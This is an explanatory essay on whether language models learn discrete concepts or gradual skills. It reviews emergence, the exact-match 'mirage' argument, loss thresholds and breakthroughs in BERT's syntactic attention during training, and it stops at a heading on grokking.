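# Do Language Models Learn Discrete Concepts or Gradual Skills?

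## What is claimed, and what "discrete" can mean

A language model is a computer program that predicts words. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers very slightly after each batch of predictions to make the next ones a little more accurate. The disagreement is over whether these adjustments produce distinct concepts, each of which a model has or lacks, or many skills that improve by degrees.

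In *And Nothing Between*, an invited talk at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Naomi Saphra argued that language models learn distinct concepts. She wrote in the abstract that researchers who study training have long assumed that learning is gradual, but that sudden gains on particular abilities have drawn wide attention. She thinks this is because "humans don't naturally think in continuous gradients, but in discrete conceptual categories". If models form such categories too, "perhaps model understanding is within our grasp". She used the same abstract for a talk at New York University that September, titled *You Know It or You Don't*.

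The claim goes against the best-known quantitative results about language models, which are smooth curves. It also matters for interpretability, the study of how models work inside. If a model has separate concepts, researchers can hope to list them and check which ones are present. But a statement like "this model knows subject-verb agreement" is a simplification if models only have skills to varying degrees.

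### How models learn, and how researchers test them

Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin, in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), use the opening "so long and thanks for": the model in their example puts 0.44 on "all", 0.33 on "the" and less on everything else. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

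Each guess is scored against the word that came next in the training text. Jurafsky and Martin define this score, the loss, as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. If the correct word was "all" and the model gave it a probability of 0.44, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. At a probability of 0.45, the loss would be about 0.80. Loss is a continuous metric because a slightly different probability gives a slightly different loss. Accuracy is not continuous, because it counts each answer as either right or wrong.

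For each weight (an adjustable number in the network), gradient descent calculates which direction of change would reduce the average loss on the current batch of text, then moves the weight a small step that way. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights and are trained on trillions of tokens.

Some of the evidence about sudden learning comes from masked language models such as BERT, which learn by guessing a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. GPT, Claude and Llama models instead predict each word only from the words before it. Both kinds commonly use attention heads, components that let the processing of one word draw on other words in the text. Some heads specialise in linking grammatically related words. In "plug a few diversified mutual funds", for instance, such a head links the object, "funds", back to its verb, "plug". Together, these heads make up a model's syntactic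 attention structure.

To follow a model through training, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of its weights at particular moments. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) had 450 checkpoints spread over 400,000 training steps of GPT-2 small, an older, modest model design. To compare whole training runs, researchers change the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of its data. Training many runs is expensive. Studies of how performance grows with model size usually plot one run per size, as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) points out. By contrast, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty runs.

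An in-distribution test uses new examples of the same kind as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ from the training data in some systematic way. The out-of-distribution test can expose differences that the in-distribution test misses. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on additions up to 35 digits long and then tested them on 40-digit additions. Models with a single layer had perfect accuracy on the lengths they had seen but failed on the longer additions, so they had not learned addition in general.

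### The argument in four premises

Laid out in steps, Saphra's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Models learn some things categorically. A model either has the concept or rule or lacks it, with few stable cases between.
2. Training dynamics and variation between runs reveal which things these are.
3. People think in categories, so a model organised by categories would be intelligible to people.
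4. An account of a model's categories makes predictions about its behaviour, so experiments can show the account to be wrong.

The first premise covers only some of what a model learns. In the abstract, Saphra mentions syntax, weight mechanisms and interpretable patterns, but does not claim that everything a model learns is like this. Zhao and colleagues, including Saphra, are firmer about the abilities that show sudden jumps: "each model firmly either *knows* or *does not know* a given concept".

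Saphra explained the reasoning behind the second premise in the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. If a structure inside a model is responsible for some function, the two should arise together. She and her colleagues saw roughly this in a masked language model, which began to improve quickly on difficult grammar immediately after a type of internal structure developed. Timing alone is weak evidence, because anything else that changed during the same part of training could also be the cause. Comparing many runs that differ only in seed helps. If the models that have the structure are also the ones that show the behaviour across such runs, the link is probably real.

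The argument relies heavily on the third premise, which has the least support. The abstract asserts that people think in categories but offers no evidence. Even if they do, a model could sort its inputs into perfectly sharp categories that match nothing people have a word for. Such categories might be harder to interpret than graded ones built from familiar concepts. Saphra allows for this by writing "perhaps."

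Premise 4 is meant to stop researchers from seeing categories in a model that aren't there. If they conclude from checkpoints that a model has acquired a grammatical rule, they should predict that it will handle kinds of sentences it never saw in training, and that a model trained from another seed will get those sentences wrong if it lacks the rule. A successful prediction favours categories only where a gradual account would have predicted something else.

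### Five things "discrete" can mean

In English, a verb agrees with its subject, so "The keys to the cabinet" takes "are", to agree with "keys". A hierarchical rule, which depends on the sentence's tree structure, gives "are". A linear rule such as "agree with the nearest noun", which depends only on word order, gives "is". After "The keys" alone, both rules give "are", so short sentences like this cannot show which rule a model has learned.

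Suppose a researcher takes many sentences of the longer kind and measures how the model divides its probability between the two verb forms. A score of 1 means that all of it goes to the correct form, and 0.5 means that the model is indifferent. Someone who calls this ability discrete could have any of five things in mind. (The numbers in the next five paragraphs are invented, to show what is possible.)

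The learning could be *abrupt in training time*. The score stays at 0.5 for most of training and then climbs to 0.8 within one per cent of the steps. A breakthrough is an abrupt change like this, in behaviour or internal structure. Everything else about the ability may still be a matter of degree. The 0.8 may be an average over nouns that range from 0.6 to 0.95, depending on how common they are. Ten seeds may give final scores spread evenly between 0.75 and 0.85, and larger models may do slightly better than smaller ones. The internal signal for "plural" may vary in strength from noun to noun.

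It could also be *abrupt across model size*. Fully trained models below some size stay near 0.5, and models just above it reach 0.8. Researchers call such an ability emergent. People often confuse this with a breakthrough, but here the horizontal axis shows separate models of different sizes. Each of the larger models may have improved to 0.8 slowly throughout training.

A third possibility is that the model is *all-or-nothing in applying a rule*. It treats every noun, rare or common, the same way it treats "keys", however many words come before the verb. This describes the rule's scope and is independent of how quickly the model learns it. The model's preference for the correct form could rise from 0.5 to 0.99 over months of training, at the same pace for every noun, in every run, and with only small differences between model sizes.

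The results could be *clustered across runs*. For example, out of a hundred seeds, about half might end near 0.4 and about half near 0.8, with hardly any in between. This distribution is bimodal, with one peak for failed runs and another for successful ones. Clustering is a property of the whole set of runs, so a single run can't show it. Even when results are clustered, each model may have improved slowly and may still do better on some nouns than on others.

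Finally, the concept could be *sharply bounded inside the model*. Interpretability researchers look for features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that track a property of the input, here whether the subject is plural. The boundary is sharp if the feature holds steady and then flips as the input moves in small steps from clearly singular to clearly plural. "Committee", which takes "is" for some speakers and "are" for others, would be a good test case. Such a boundary could form slowly, and it could form in every training run. The model's behaviour could also stay graded despite the sharp boundary, if its verb prediction depends on both the feature and the nearest noun.

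Some of these imply others under extra assumptions. If a rule is either fully on or fully off at every checkpoint, a model that acquires it must do so suddenly. If every finished model has the rule either fully or not at all, and different seeds produce different outcomes, the runs will cluster. The reverse inferences fail because a sudden gain can be patchy, and so can the models in both clusters.

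In real models, too, learning can be discrete in one sense but not in another. Jian and Manning tracked when GPT-2 small began to distinguish verbs of giving, such as "sell", which take a recipient after "to the", from verbs of motion, such as "walk", which take a place. They compared the model's predictions after different verbs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows smoothly as they diverge. Predictions for the two classes diverged within the first few hundred steps, 50 steps before predictions for verbs of the same class did. The gap between the classes peaked at step 3,000, while the differences within each class kept growing until the end of training. So the model learned the distinction between classes abruptly, but learned the differences between individual verbs over a much longer period. Three seeds gave similar results,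 though three runs are too few to reveal clusters.

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) studies a much smaller toy model, with two layers and two attention heads. In each of three runs, it organised itself into categories rapidly, within 5,000 training iterations, and the paper describes the resulting boundary as smooth. This is a reason not to infer sharp internal boundaries from fast learning, though it proves nothing about large models.

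Saphra's argument relies on some of these senses more than others. Premise 1 is mostly about all-or-nothing rules. Premise 2 treats breakthroughs and clustered runs as evidence for such rules, which is a substantive assumption because either can occur without them. Reading concepts directly from a model's internal activity also requires fairly sharp boundaries within the model. Abruptness across model size supports her conclusion least, although the debate over emergence has mainly been about it.

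### The case for gradual learning

A gradualist need not deny that some learning curves are steep. The claim is that steepness is all there is to it.

Gradient descent changes a model in small steps (Quanta Magazine speaks of "trillions of tiny tweaks"), and no single step installs a rule. If checkpoints are saved close enough together, a sudden improvement should look gradual. The model's outputs are probabilities, which can also change gradually. If an update raises the probability of "are" from 0.49 to 0.51, a right-or-wrong test on that sentence changes from fail to pass, and a researcher who looks only at accuracy sees an ability appear suddenly. On this view, having a concept is a bit like being tall, in that the observer chooses the cut-off that determines which models have it.

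The gradualist's best evidence is the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computing power used, regularly enough that developers can plan with them. Jurafsky and Martin cite the finding that, for a given amount of computing power *C*, the best number of parameters and the best number of training tokens each grow in proportion to the square root of *C*. With a hundred times the computing power, a developer should build a model about ten times larger and train it on about ten times as much text. Even Zhao and colleagues, who think the sudden jumps are real, accept that performance on most benchmarks follows a smooth law. A list of exceptions chosen because they were striking looks weak compared with a short formula that covers many models.

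Saphra has offered two answers. In an earlier talk, *Interpreting Training*, she said that the field had found smooth laws because researchers had been studying small image-classification datasets, and that text and tests of discrete reasoning had since revealed discontinuities. More recently, according to the episode description of a podcast interview, The Information Bottleneck's *Training Is Nothing Like Learning with Naomi Saphra (Harvard)* (2026), she argues that the smooth loss curve hides several abrupt reorganisations. This could well be right for something like subject-verb agreement. The loss averages over every word the model predicts, and only a small share of those words are verbs whose form is in doubt, so a sudden gain on them would barely change the average. But because the curve would look smooth with or without hidden jumps, its smoothness isn't evidence for or against them.

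It is more useful to look for models that stay in between. If learning is entirely gradual, it should be easy to find models that apply the hierarchical rule to, say, 60% of nouns and keep doing so as training continues. If such models are rare, or soon come to apply the rule to nearly all nouns or almost none, then the small size of each update is weak evidence for gradual learning, because small updates can also carry a model to one of two stable outcomes. Both views can also be partly right. Zhao and colleagues hold that an individual run succeeds or fails outright, while the chance of success changes smoothly as models grow.

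## Sudden gains as models grow, and whether the metric creates them

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues gave the usual definition of an emergent ability: one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

Their examples are now dated, since they come from the models of 2020 to 2022. Several use BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. In one test, a model must add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones after seeing two solved examples in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, until the version with 13 billion parameters did sharply better. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion parameters. Models also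 improved abruptly at unscrambling words.

Results on Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands how a word's meaning shifts between sentences, show why people thought these gains were unpredictable. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google then built PaLM without the design changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed, and it beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

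Model size alone does not determine whether a model can do a task. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while much larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data and differences in design might explain this.

BIG-Bench's developers also devised two scores that sort tasks by the shape of their curves. Zhao and colleagues use one, "breakthroughness", to measure emergence and the other, "linearity", to measure how smoothly performance responds to scale. Both scores divide the total gain between the worst and best results by a measure of the step size between neighbouring models. Breakthroughness uses the median step, which one huge step barely affects, while linearity uses the root mean square, which one huge step inflates.

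Suppose five models of increasing size score 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.63. The gain is 0.61 and the median step is 0.01, so breakthroughness is 61, while linearity is about 2. If the scores are 0.03, 0.18, 0.33, 0.48 and 0.63 instead, every step is 0.15 and both measures equal 4. Neither measure distinguishes a true jump from a steep slope between two widely spaced sizes, and both are calculated from whatever metric the researcher chose.

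### How exact-match scoring can produce a jump

That choice of metric is the target of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They start from the scaling laws. If the loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow, then the probability *p* of getting a token right, which is *e* to the power of minus the loss, rises smoothly too. Now suppose that an answer is *k* tokens long and the researcher gives credit only when all of them are right. If the tokens are independent, the model succeeds with probability *p* to the power *k*. For answers of ten tokens, this gives:

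| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising the per-token accuracy *p* from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only about 0.1 to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.95, half as large an improvement, adds about 0.5. The number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the improvement in *p*. Small test sets exaggerate the contrast. On 100 questions, a model with *p* at 0.50 would get all of them wrong about nine times out of ten, and a researcher would conclude that it had no ability.

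The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, though they find that the approximation still matches the general shape of the published jumps. When a model adds numbers, one missed carry can spoil several digits. If errors cluster in this way, the model gets more whole answers right than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where each answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, a model with *p* at 0.80 would get 80% of answers right, with no compounding to produce a jump. So the arithmetic applies best to a model that gets digits right more or less one at a time, without a procedure for the whole sum. Whether large models work this way is part of the dispute.

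### What the tests found

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the idea on four GPT-3 models of different sizes, which they had multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. As model size increased, exact-match accuracy jumped for answers four or five digits long. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer), performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model beat chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

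This is good evidence that exact match exaggerated the jump in arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that nothing abrupt happened, because there were only four model sizes (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters), and a sudden change could have occurred within the 26-fold gap between the last two.

For other model families, they had to rely on published BIG-Bench results. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any sign of emergence by the breakthroughness formula. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option. When they rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks with a continuous metric, the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

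Schaeffer and colleagues found that 92% of the abilities Wei had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench were labelled under one of two metrics. The other 8% were labelled under some other metric. Zhao and colleagues cite this work as showing that 8% of the high-breakthroughness datasets in BIG-Bench remain emergent, but Schaeffer and colleagues did not rescore those tasks with a continuous metric to check whether the gains were still abrupt. The 92% would also be less striking if BIG-Bench used those two metrics for most of its tasks anyway.

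They also created emergent abilities on purpose in networks that process images. One kind of network compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, and its average error fell smoothly as the network grew. When they instead counted the pictures with an error below a fixed cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed the same kind of jump when every character in a sequence had to be right. A metric can therefore make smooth improvement look like a jump, but whether it did so for a language model has to be checked for each ability.

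*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* reaches a more modest conclusion in its published version than its title suggests. The researchers called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities in the preprint, but only "possibly responsible for some" of them in the published version. They add that they do not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was blunter in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

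### What a smoother score leaves unexplained

The compounding argument applies only to answers several tokens long. Wei and colleagues had already considered exact match as an explanation and called it incomplete, because abrupt gains also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an option. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grade also has a threshold. This is true of a single question, where a tiny change in probability can move the correct option from second place to first. But a benchmark averages over hundreds or thousands of questions, and if the questions crossed their thresholds at different model sizes, the average would rise gradually. A steep rise means that many questions crossed at about the same size, and the threshold does not explain why they would do so together.

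Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) pointed out a problem with the Brier score evidence as well, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. The score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. Take a test with four options, each correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average. A model that always gives each option a probability of one quarter scores 0.75, half as much, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues think that only the largest model did better than uniform guessing on the four LaMDA tasks, in which case the ability would still look abrupt. They had to infer how the published scores were scaled, so this reading is uncertain.

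A similar problem affects perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), Xia, Artetxe and colleagues found that the perplexity of correct answers improved smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues object that wrong answers can become more probable at the same time, and a model can choose well only if it makes the correct answer more probable than the wrong ones. On six tasks with breakthroughs, accuracy rose steeply once the model's perplexity on held-out text dropped below 8. The gap between correct and incorrect options began to widen at the same point in models with 30 billion and 175 billion parameters. This gap is also a continuous metric, and it is closer to the ability in question than the perplexity of correct answers alone, yet it showed a turning point.

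Even the right continuous metric may not reveal how a model does a task. For example, small models might guess the leading digits of a sum from the rough size of the numbers, while large models carry properly from column to column. If medium-sized models mix the two methods, the number of correct digits could rise smoothly with model size even though the method changes completely. Steady refinement of a single method can also produce a steep curve. To distinguish a change of method from refinement, researchers need to look inside the models or choose sums on which the methods give different answers.

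Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. In slides from a Stanford seminar, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), the ReFORM Reading Group doubts that many of the capabilities people care about are smooth functions of per-token probability. For someone who needs working programs, a rise from 11% to 60% is a real change even if the underlying probabilities rose smoothly. But it is poor evidence that the model has acquired a concept, because the table above shows the same rise with no concept involved.

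Some size thresholds do not depend on the metric. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. Wei and colleagues had suggested that reasoning in many steps may have a similar minimum, since each step may need its own layer. The retrieval result shows that sharp limits on ability can exist, but not that they caused the jumps in BIG-Bench. Even a model with enough layers may not learn the solution in training. The split between successful and failed runs that Zhao and colleagues report also persists when they measure loss instead of accuracy.

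### Loss instead of size

Du and colleagues propose plotting abilities against pre-training loss, the average loss on the training text, because they think it is a better measure of how much a model has learned than its size or training computation. A small model with plenty of good training data can outperform a larger one with less. LLaMA-13B, for example, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, despite using less computation.

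To test this, they trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenization and basic design, and evaluated them on 12 datasets. Three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with at most 500 billion for the rest. The researchers saved a checkpoint of these three about every 43 billion tokens. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

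On eight of the datasets, including reading comprehension and common-sense inference, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve. Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

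The older definition follows from this one. Suppose that the amount of training text is fixed and a model with *N* parameters has a loss of *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α, where *L*∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and *N*₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. If an ability requires a loss below a threshold η, the model needs more than *N*₀(η − *L*∞)^(−1/α) parameters. More or better text shifts the curve and changes the required size, which may be why GPT-3 and LaMDA crossed the threshold at different sizes.

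Continuous metrics did not remove the threshold. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability models assigned to the correct option also stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score fell before then, but only towards 0.75, the score for uniform guessing. For the word problems, Du and colleagues report only exact match. Those problems require several steps of reasoning, so errors can compound, and the objection that the metric creates the threshold still applies.

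Zhao and colleagues attribute the jump on MMLU mainly to models first having to learn how to answer multiple-choice questions. This may explain part of the jump but can hardly explain all of it, because performance on RACE, a reading-comprehension test with a similar format, improved from the beginning. Du and colleagues suggest that the four late datasets are harder.

Once loss falls below 2.2, performance on MMLU climbs gradually, so the curve has a bend rather than a jump. This fits the view that models need certain basics before they can make any progress on hard questions, and then improve by degrees. The 2.2 figure also depends on the text and tokens used to measure loss, so it is not directly comparable to the perplexity of 8 that Xia and colleagues found, even though that corresponds to a similar loss of about 2.1.

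### Can anyone predict the jumps?

Emergence was supposed to be unpredictable as well as abrupt, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tests how well performance on individual tasks can be forecast. The researchers note that average loss can change smoothly while performance improves steadily on some tasks and levels off or gets worse on others. They trained a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. The method also worked on model families it had not seen. The researchers argue that it does better partly because it uses individual token losses, and averaging them discards useful information.

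*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) uses a simpler formula, based on training computation and the amount of context in the prompt. Its predictions were accurate for versions of Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Those sizes are too close together to provide much evidence about abilities that appear over a hundredfold increase in size.

These results make it harder to claim that performance on individual tasks is unpredictable in general. They are weaker evidence that abrupt gains can be predicted, because a low average error over 66 tasks could hide large misses on a few. Reviews of the field still treat the matter as open. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks abrupt on a right-or-wrong metric and smooth on a finer one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents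 the suddenness as contested. A convincing forecast would have to give the model size or loss at which a flat curve will start to rise, and do so before any model has reached that point.

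## Sudden changes within one training run

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied breakthroughs within a single training run by testing BERT at successive checkpoints. Saphra, one of the colleagues, based her remarks on grammar in Quanta Magazine on this work. The researchers measured the model's syntactic attention structure and its grammatical ability separately, then interfered with training to find out whether the ability depended on the structure.

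### Scoring the structure and the grammar

In "birds build ugly nests", "ugly" depends on "nests", and "nests" depends on "build" as its object. Linguists call "nests" the parent of "ugly" and "build" the parent of "nests". If "nests" is the hidden word that BERT has to predict, "ugly" and "build" are both useful clues. The heads that make up syntactic attention structure specialise in links like these.

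Each head gives every pair of words an attention weight, which sets how much the processing of one word draws on the other. For each head and each word, Chen and colleagues treated the other word with the largest weight in either direction as the predicted parent. For each type of grammatical relation, they kept the head whose predictions were most accurate. The unlabeled attachment score is the share of words whose parent the chosen head predicts correctly. They calculated it on 1,000 documents from the Wall Street Journal.

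The score measures where attention goes, but a head can attend to the right word without affecting the model's prediction. This is one reason Chen and colleagues went on to intervene in training instead of only observing it.

They measured grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 tests with 1,000 pairs of sentences each. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical, as with "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". BERT does not directly give a probability for a whole sentence, so the researchers hid one word at a time and added up the logarithms of the probabilities BERT gave to the hidden words. BERT gets a point if the grammatical sentence has the higher total, so guessing would earn 50%.

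### Locating a break

To date a breakthrough, Chen and colleagues looked for the point where a curve accelerates most:

break(*f*, Δ) = the step *t* that maximises [*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

Here *f*(*t*) is the score at step *t*, and Δ is a distance that the researcher chooses. The first bracket is the gain just after *t* and the second is the gain just before it. Suppose that a model's attachment score, measured every 5,000 steps from step 10,000 to step 35,000, is 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.67. (These numbers are invented.) With Δ at 5,000 steps, the calculation goes like this:

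| Step | Score | Gain before | Gain after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 20,000 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 25,000 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.06 | −0.30 |
| 30,000 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.05 |

The break is at step 20,000, where the rise begins. Chen and colleagues call such a point an onset. For a measure like loss, where lower is better, the sign has to be reversed.

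The formula always returns a step, even for a curve with no real break. If the scores were 0.20, 0.30, 0.41, 0.51 and 0.61, it would put a break at step 15,000, where the difference is just 0.01. The formula can show when a breakthrough happened, but only if the size of the difference shows that there was one. The result also depends on Δ and on how often the researchers saved checkpoints.

### Structure first, then grammar

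Chen and colleagues trained the standard 12-layer BERT-Base model on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, using three random seeds. They analysed the first 300,000 steps because training became numerically unstable in some longer runs.

In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attachment score rose sharply at the start of this drop, a point the researchers call the structure onset, and then levelled off while the loss kept falling. Shortly afterwards, BLiMP accuracy began to climb quickly, which they call the capabilities onset. They found a similar pattern in five runs of MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT models trained from different seeds, but those checkpoints were too far apart to show which change came first.

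The use of right-or-wrong metrics does not explain the jump well here. Chen and colleagues replaced the attachment score with the amount of attention on the correct word, and BLiMP accuracy with the grammatical sentence's share of the probability given to the pair. Both continuous metrics still showed a clear break. They also considered whether the optimiser had started to take longer steps, which would squeeze ordinary learning into less time. The breaks remained when they replotted the curves against the distance the weights had moved.

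The loss drop looks abrupt because it takes up only a thirtieth of the period that the researchers analysed. But it lasted around 10,000 updates, each on a batch of 256 passages, so BERT processed about 2.5 million passages during it.

The three runs also went through the change at about the same time, so the learning was abrupt in training time but not clustered across runs. The change does not show that BERT learned a rule and then applied it everywhere. Average accuracy on BLiMP was only 74% after 100,000 steps. Accuracy improved clearly on most of the 67 tests at the capabilities onset, but fell on some at the structure onset.

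### Suppressing the structure

Because timing alone is weak evidence, Chen and colleagues also changed what the model was trained to minimise by adding a regulariser, an extra term in the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum of the attention weights between grammatically related words)

For each related pair, the sum uses the largest weight that any head in the model gives to the link. When λ is positive, attention between related words adds to the loss, so training suppresses the structure; a negative λ promotes it. The researchers compared ordinary training with promoting the structure throughout, suppressing it throughout, and suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps. The results below are averages over three seeds.

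| Training | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

With the structure suppressed throughout training, neither onset was clearly visible, and the model did worse on grammar. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, but their results support a weaker claim. Guessing scores 0.50, and suppression reduced the model's margin over chance by about 30% at 100,000 steps and by about half at 300,000, where the standard errors are large (0.05 for both the ordinary and the suppressed models). A model without the structure still gets many of the pairs right, and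 the researchers say that it eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it needs.

Promoting the structure throughout training made the loss much worse and barely changed the grammar score. So a model seems to need a certain amount of the structure, and more doesn't help. The timing also fits this, because the grammar score in these models began rising sharply before the attachment score stopped rising.

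The suppressed models' loss also began to fall sharply, but at about 6,000 steps, long before the structure onset in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues call this the alternative strategy onset. They think these models were learning to guess a hidden word from the general content of the surrounding text, wherever in the passage the clues were. As evidence, they report that predictions improved first for words in long stretches of text and only later for words in short phrases, and that attention was less concentrated on nearby words. They consider the attention evidence weak because attention weights do not directly measure importance.

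This alternative competes with the grammatical structure. When the researchers lifted the suppression after 3,000 steps, the structure appeared sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training, and the loss at 100,000 steps was slightly but significantly lower. BLiMP scores did not improve significantly, and the advantage in loss had disappeared by 300,000 steps. When the researchers waited to lift the suppression until after the model had learned the alternative, the structure did not rise sharply. Lifting it in the middle of the alternative's breakthrough produced the worst models.

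As the period of suppression got longer, the rise in structure came later and became smaller, until there was no clear break. The outcomes therefore changed gradually, although Chen and colleagues describe a choice between two transitions.

The researchers raise two further reasons for caution. The regulariser may have changed something closely related to the structure, and that other factor may have been responsible for the observed effects. Poor training settings can also cause sudden transitions, so these breakthroughs might disappear with a better architecture and optimiser.

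### No correlation across seeds

If the structure supports grammar, one might expect models with more of it to be better at grammar. Chen and colleagues checked this in all 25 MultiBERTs models, which differ only in their random seed, and found no significant correlation between the attachment score and either BLiMP accuracy or loss. (For BLiMP they report an R² of −317. An ordinary straight-line fit cannot produce a negative value on its own data, so the figure is no guide to how weak the relationship is.)

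The finding could mean that the structure is a by-product of training. Chen and colleagues compare such a structure to the human chin, which may have no function of its own. But the same result would follow if grammar required a minimum amount of structure and all 25 models had reached it. Differences above that minimum would then not matter, just as extra structure did not matter in the promoted models.

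Comparing seeds helps most when some runs have the structure and others lack it, but there is no sign that ordinary BERT training ever produces a model without it. The suppression experiment is therefore the main evidence for a causal link.

### A sudden change in a very small model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for sudden changes in a model with 3.6 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of the smallest GPT-3 model in the emergence debate. They trained it with five random seeds to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, and studied the text it generated during training.

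Between points 230 and 250 of a run of 600, several features of the output changed at once. The paper calls these units steps in some places and epochs in others, so it is unclear how much training each one represents. The average length of correctly spelled words began to climb from about 1.5 characters towards 2.5. The number of different misspelled words peaked and then collapsed. Early on, the model often produced "y" by itself, then "yo" for a short time, and finally "you". The loss curve was smooth throughout.

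Hong and Hong argue that their measures are continuous and so avoid the metric objection. But they counted a word as correct only if it appeared in the training text, and they always had the model output the most probable character. Both choices bring back the kind of threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues warned about.

Hong and Hong's main statistical measure also has a simpler explanation. They divided the output into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each, and divided the variance of each count by its mean. Early in training, this ratio was close to 1 for correct words and lower for incorrect words. By the end, the pattern had reversed, which they interpret as a sign of reorganisation. But if each word is correct with probability *q*, independently of the others, the ratio is exactly 1 − *q* for correct words and *q* for incorrect ones. The two ratios therefore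 swap places when *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.9, whether the rise is sudden or slow.

The agreement between seeds shows that the timing was not an accident of one run, but one tiny model that is just learning to spell is weak evidence about language models in general. Hong and Hong did not examine the model's internals, and they say that the connection to its internal changes remains an open question.

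### Grokking

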